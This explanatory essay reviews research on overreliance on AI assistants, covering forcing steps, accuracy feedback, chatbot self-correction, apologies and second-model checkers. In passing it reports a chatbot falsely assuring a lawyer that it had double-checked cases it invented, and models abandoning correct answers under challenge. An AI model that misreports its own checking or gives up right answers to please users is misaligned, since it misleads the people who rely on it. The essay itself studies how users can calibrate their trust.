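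People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered changes missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but no group did significantly better than the people who had no extra step. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with roughly half the odds of a correct verdict. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this question reduced overreliance most effectively, but their figures don't establish that it reduced overreliance at all. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected sound drafts or in how demanding they found the work.

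Bo and colleagues had all participants, including the comparison group, answer before seeing GPT-4o's advice. Participants whose advice only implied an answer were better at keeping their own right answers, but they took significantly longer. The study also found that reliance fell on both good and bad advice, which fits the estimate from the meal experiment. In some conditions, people's confidence rose most when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice.

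Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made users draft their own reply before it answered. Another showed its answer for 15 seconds at a time, and a third showed it only while the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys. All six increased people's workload, the time they took, and their sense that the writing was their own. Chen and Gero didn't measure whether people caught more errors, and feeling more ownership wouldn't help someone who had copied a false claim.

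Working alone first also takes time that people may not have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time tended to write better essays if they began without the model. When time was short, people who had the model from the start did better.

Forcing can fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

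Answering first might harm the woman on warfarin. She would probably guess that ibuprofen is fine, and a false reassurance from the assistant would then look like confirmation. A 30-second wait would help only if she spent it reading the leaflet.

### Finding out whether past answers were right

Forcing doesn't tell a user whether she made the right choice. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted their trust to an adviser's record when they learned the correct answers, but hardly did so otherwise. In Trattner's formula, this feedback supplies the number of answers checked and the number that were right. Without it, the user has only what she has heard about the assistant.

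Kubsch thinks feedback explains why AI can help inexperienced workers without making them dependent. He cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which the least skilled workers gained most from an AI assistant, and workers still did better during outages than they had before getting it. Each time they used a suggestion, they saw how a customer reacted. By contrast, someone who asks an AI about ibuprofen may never learn whether the answer was right, or may learn that it was wrong when they have a bleed.

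A product could supply some of this feedback by, for example, picking one answer in twenty at random, having a pharmacist review it, and showing the user the result. The choice has to be random because reviewing only odd-looking answers would teach the user little about the plausible ones.

But one person's spot checks wouldn't tell her much. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of passing twenty random checks in a row, and one that is right 97% of the time has a 54% chance. Twenty clean checks are therefore only about 4.5 times as likely with the better assistant. The difference in accuracy still matters in the ibuprofen example, where she should check the first assistant's reassurance but can accept the second's. To tell the two apart reliably, the provider would have to pool checks from many users.

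The provider could then publish the results by topic and model version. This would help because people struggle to generalise from a model's successes and failures in one field to another, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people in three domains catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately. A company that keeps its own record could choose easy questions, so users would have more reason to believe an outside auditor.

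Products could also mix in test questions with known answers. These measure the assistant's reliability, whereas deliberately planted errors measure the user's vigilance. Kubsch proposes planting errors in school science that contradict something the student has already shown she knows, so if she misses one, she had the knowledge to catch it but didn't use it. The teacher can then estimate both her sensitivity and her criterion, provided she doesn't take the errors as a sign that someone is grading her checking.

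Planting false claims about drugs in a real health assistant would be hard to justify, even if the assistant revealed them a moment later. The assistant could instead ask users to judge past answers that experts have checked, then show them the experts' verdicts.

### When the chatbot admits a mistake

An assistant can also give feedback by correcting itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew later corrected the claim for some participants, while others got the correction from a web page or from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

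All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally, by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when the correction came from elsewhere. Its expertise ratings differed by a similar amount.

Sen and Lee's experiment shows that self-correction damaged trust in Drew less than outside correction did, or possibly increased it. It does not establish their conclusion that self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged, because people rated Drew only at the end and no group met a Drew that made no mistake.

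It also doesn't show that Drew deserved the extra trust. One participant inferred that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but the researchers had planned both the error and its correction. An assistant that really can find its own errors does deserve more trust. Suppose it gets 90 answers in 100 right and corrects six of its ten errors before the user acts on them. She ends up with 96 right answers, enough to stop checking in the ibuprofen example. If it corrects only one, she ends up with 91 and should keep checking.

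A user can't tell a careful assistant from an error-prone one just by counting corrections, because she doesn't see the errors that remain. Frequent corrections may mean that an assistant checks its work well or that it makes a lot of mistakes. A correction that comes only after she objects is even weaker evidence of careful checking, since models sometimes give up right answers when challenged.

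People who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more when Drew corrected itself (correlation 0.38), but not when the correction came from elsewhere. Sen and Lee therefore recommend building rapport. This seems an unwise way to calibrate trust, because rapport is not evidence of accuracy. Sen and Lee themselves cite research suggesting that a social connection makes users more susceptible to a chatbot's misinformation.

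Chatbots often apologise as well. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between a chatbot's apologies to a fictional user after it had got a reservation time wrong, made a sexist career suggestion or invented a reference. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an empathic one acknowledged the harm, and an explanatory one gave a cause. People preferred explanatory apologies overall and empathic ones for the sexist suggestion, but had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference.

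The study measured which apology people liked, so it can't show whether any of them restores trust. Only the explanatory apologies gave Alice much information about the chatbot's next answer. If the error was a missed time difference, she knows what to look for next time. After the invented reference, the chatbot explained that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. That explanation gives Alice reason to doubt the replacement reference too. In the scenario she thanks the chatbot and accepts the replacement, but her trust would have been warranted only after she looked it up.

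An explanation may also be false, as when ChatGPT assured a lawyer that it had double-checked cases it had invented. Participants seem to have distinguished between kinds of error. They were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it gave the wrong time than after it invented a reference or made a sexist suggestion.

### Asking a second model

A user might rely on another model to find errors that the assistant doesn't correct. *Trust, but Don't Verify* found that models were much better at detecting fabricated statistics in isolation than among several sources. In one test, an analyst in an office chat supports a claim about customer retention with a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide. With 2,400 customers, it should be about 3.5 points wide. All six models named this flaw at least 95% of the time when shown the claim alone. Across all the group chats, though,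 fabricated statistics gave a source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did.

This suggests giving a model one source at a time. But when the researchers asked for a review of a single claim, the models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so general criticism doesn't help users tell valid claims from false ones. An objection that identifies a specific flaw is more informative, but the models didn't always find the flaw. The best model identified an impossible statistic in a marketing claim only 23% of the time.

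The researchers also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 became somewhat more selective, while two open models became more trusting of fabricated and valid statistics alike, so the researchers' conclusion that the checklist produced blanket scepticism is a little too strong. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means adopting the analyst's figure, GPT-5.4's reliance on the analyst fell by 0.22 when the statistics were fabricated and by 0.04 when they were valid. For Claude Opus 4.5, the falls were 0.39 and 0.18. The models tested are no longer the newest, and a user would rarely know in advance which errors to list.

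Kubsch objects that each new verdict is one more output for the user to accept or reject, and this applies to better checkers too. He accepts that a user can ask a model to check a step or argue the other side, but thinks she defeats her own purpose if she also lets it make the final judgement.

A user can have good reason to trust a checker's verdict without judging the claim herself. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, 900 of them true, and a checker approves 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. It approves 855 true claims and 20 false ones, so an approved claim is 97.7% likely to be true. If a second checker is equally good and its errors are independent of the first's, both will approve about 812 true claims and 4 false ones, which raises the figure to 99.5%. A user who knows these records can accept an approved claim about drugs without knowing any pharmacology. She still makes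 the final judgement, but she bases it on how well the checkers perform.

Kubsch describes science similarly. Researchers rely on results they can't check themselves, and each check needs to catch only some of the errors because later checks catch more. He thinks someone using an AI alone lacks this protection because she is the only one checking its answers. That is true of an ordinary chat, but a product could add other checks, such as a drug database, another company's model and pharmacists who review a sample of answers.

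The reply depends heavily on the checkers' errors being independent. If both checkers miss the same 20 false claims, the second check adds nothing. *Trust, but Don't Verify* gives some reason to worry about shared errors, since models from four different families all gave weight to fabricated statistics. A database or a pharmacist is more likely to catch errors that models share. Kubsch's objection is also stronger for students, because a student can learn from a reliable verdict that an answer is right without understanding why.

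### Training users or changing the interface

Kubsch wants the main safeguard to be in the user. He calls an interface's protection a "walled garden" because it ends when the user opens a different assistant. She could take with her the habit of lateral reading, which means leaving a source to see what others say about it. She also needs some knowledge of the subject, as the student with the bouncing ball did. Kubsch proposes that students judge the AI's claims from the start, while teachers prompt them to check and gradually withdraw the prompts.

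He acknowledges that nobody knows whether the habit would outlast the prompts. His evidence comes from studies that changed the AI rather than training the user. In a 2024 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which didn't measure vigilance, students whose AI gave them answers did well in practice but worse in a later exam without it. Students whose AI tutor withheld answers avoided this harm, though they did no better in the exam than students who had never used AI.

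Other evidence also favours intervening at the moment of decision over training people beforehand. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which cognitive forcing, which prompts people to think more carefully as they decide, improved doctors' diagnoses more than teaching them about errors in reasoning did. Seabrooke and colleagues retested *Bad News*, a game meant to teach players to spot misinformation, and found no benefit. But these kinds of training were short or general, and months of practice at checking AI answers might work better.

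Training may also be most useful to the people who need it least. Kubsch cites research in which people with little expertise followed AI advice more, and people with more schooling checked AI answers more often. He expects classrooms that introduce AI the same way to everyone to widen the gap between students. In a trial by Dai and colleagues, high achievers benefited from AI they could use on demand, while the lowest achievers disengaged from it. But when the researchers made its use compulsory and added hints, the lowest achievers gained most, so careful design can also narrow the gap.

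Forcing also works better for some people than for others. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, forcing helped people spot the right ingredient to remove about equally whether or not they enjoy effortful thinking. Success rates rose from 8% to 29% among those who do and from 9% to 26% among those who don't. When people also had to find the best replacement, the rate rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking, but the rise from 3% to 6% among the others was not statistically significant. In the psychiatric study, forcing failed particularly among people who don't enjoy such thinking.

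Making checks easier demands less of users than making them compulsory, and an interface can reserve compulsory steps for the claims that need them. In the earlier ledger, when believing a falsehood did a lot of harm, a user did better by checking only exact details than by checking everything. An interface might also respond to users' behavior. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who relied too much kept returning to the model's answer, while more careful users read the task closely and worked more independently after checking the answer. Some over-reliant users hesitated and asked follow-up questions but adopted the answer anyway, so prompting users to ask "are you sure?" would probably achieve little.

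An interface can also alert users to a risk they don't know about, which general training in checking can't do. The woman on warfarin doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous for her, so she might not check even if she usually does when the stakes are high. An assistant could ask what other medicines she takes before it answers, and then show her the relevant warning. If the assistant doesn't ask, she needs to have learned to look up any new medicine in her warfarin leaflet.
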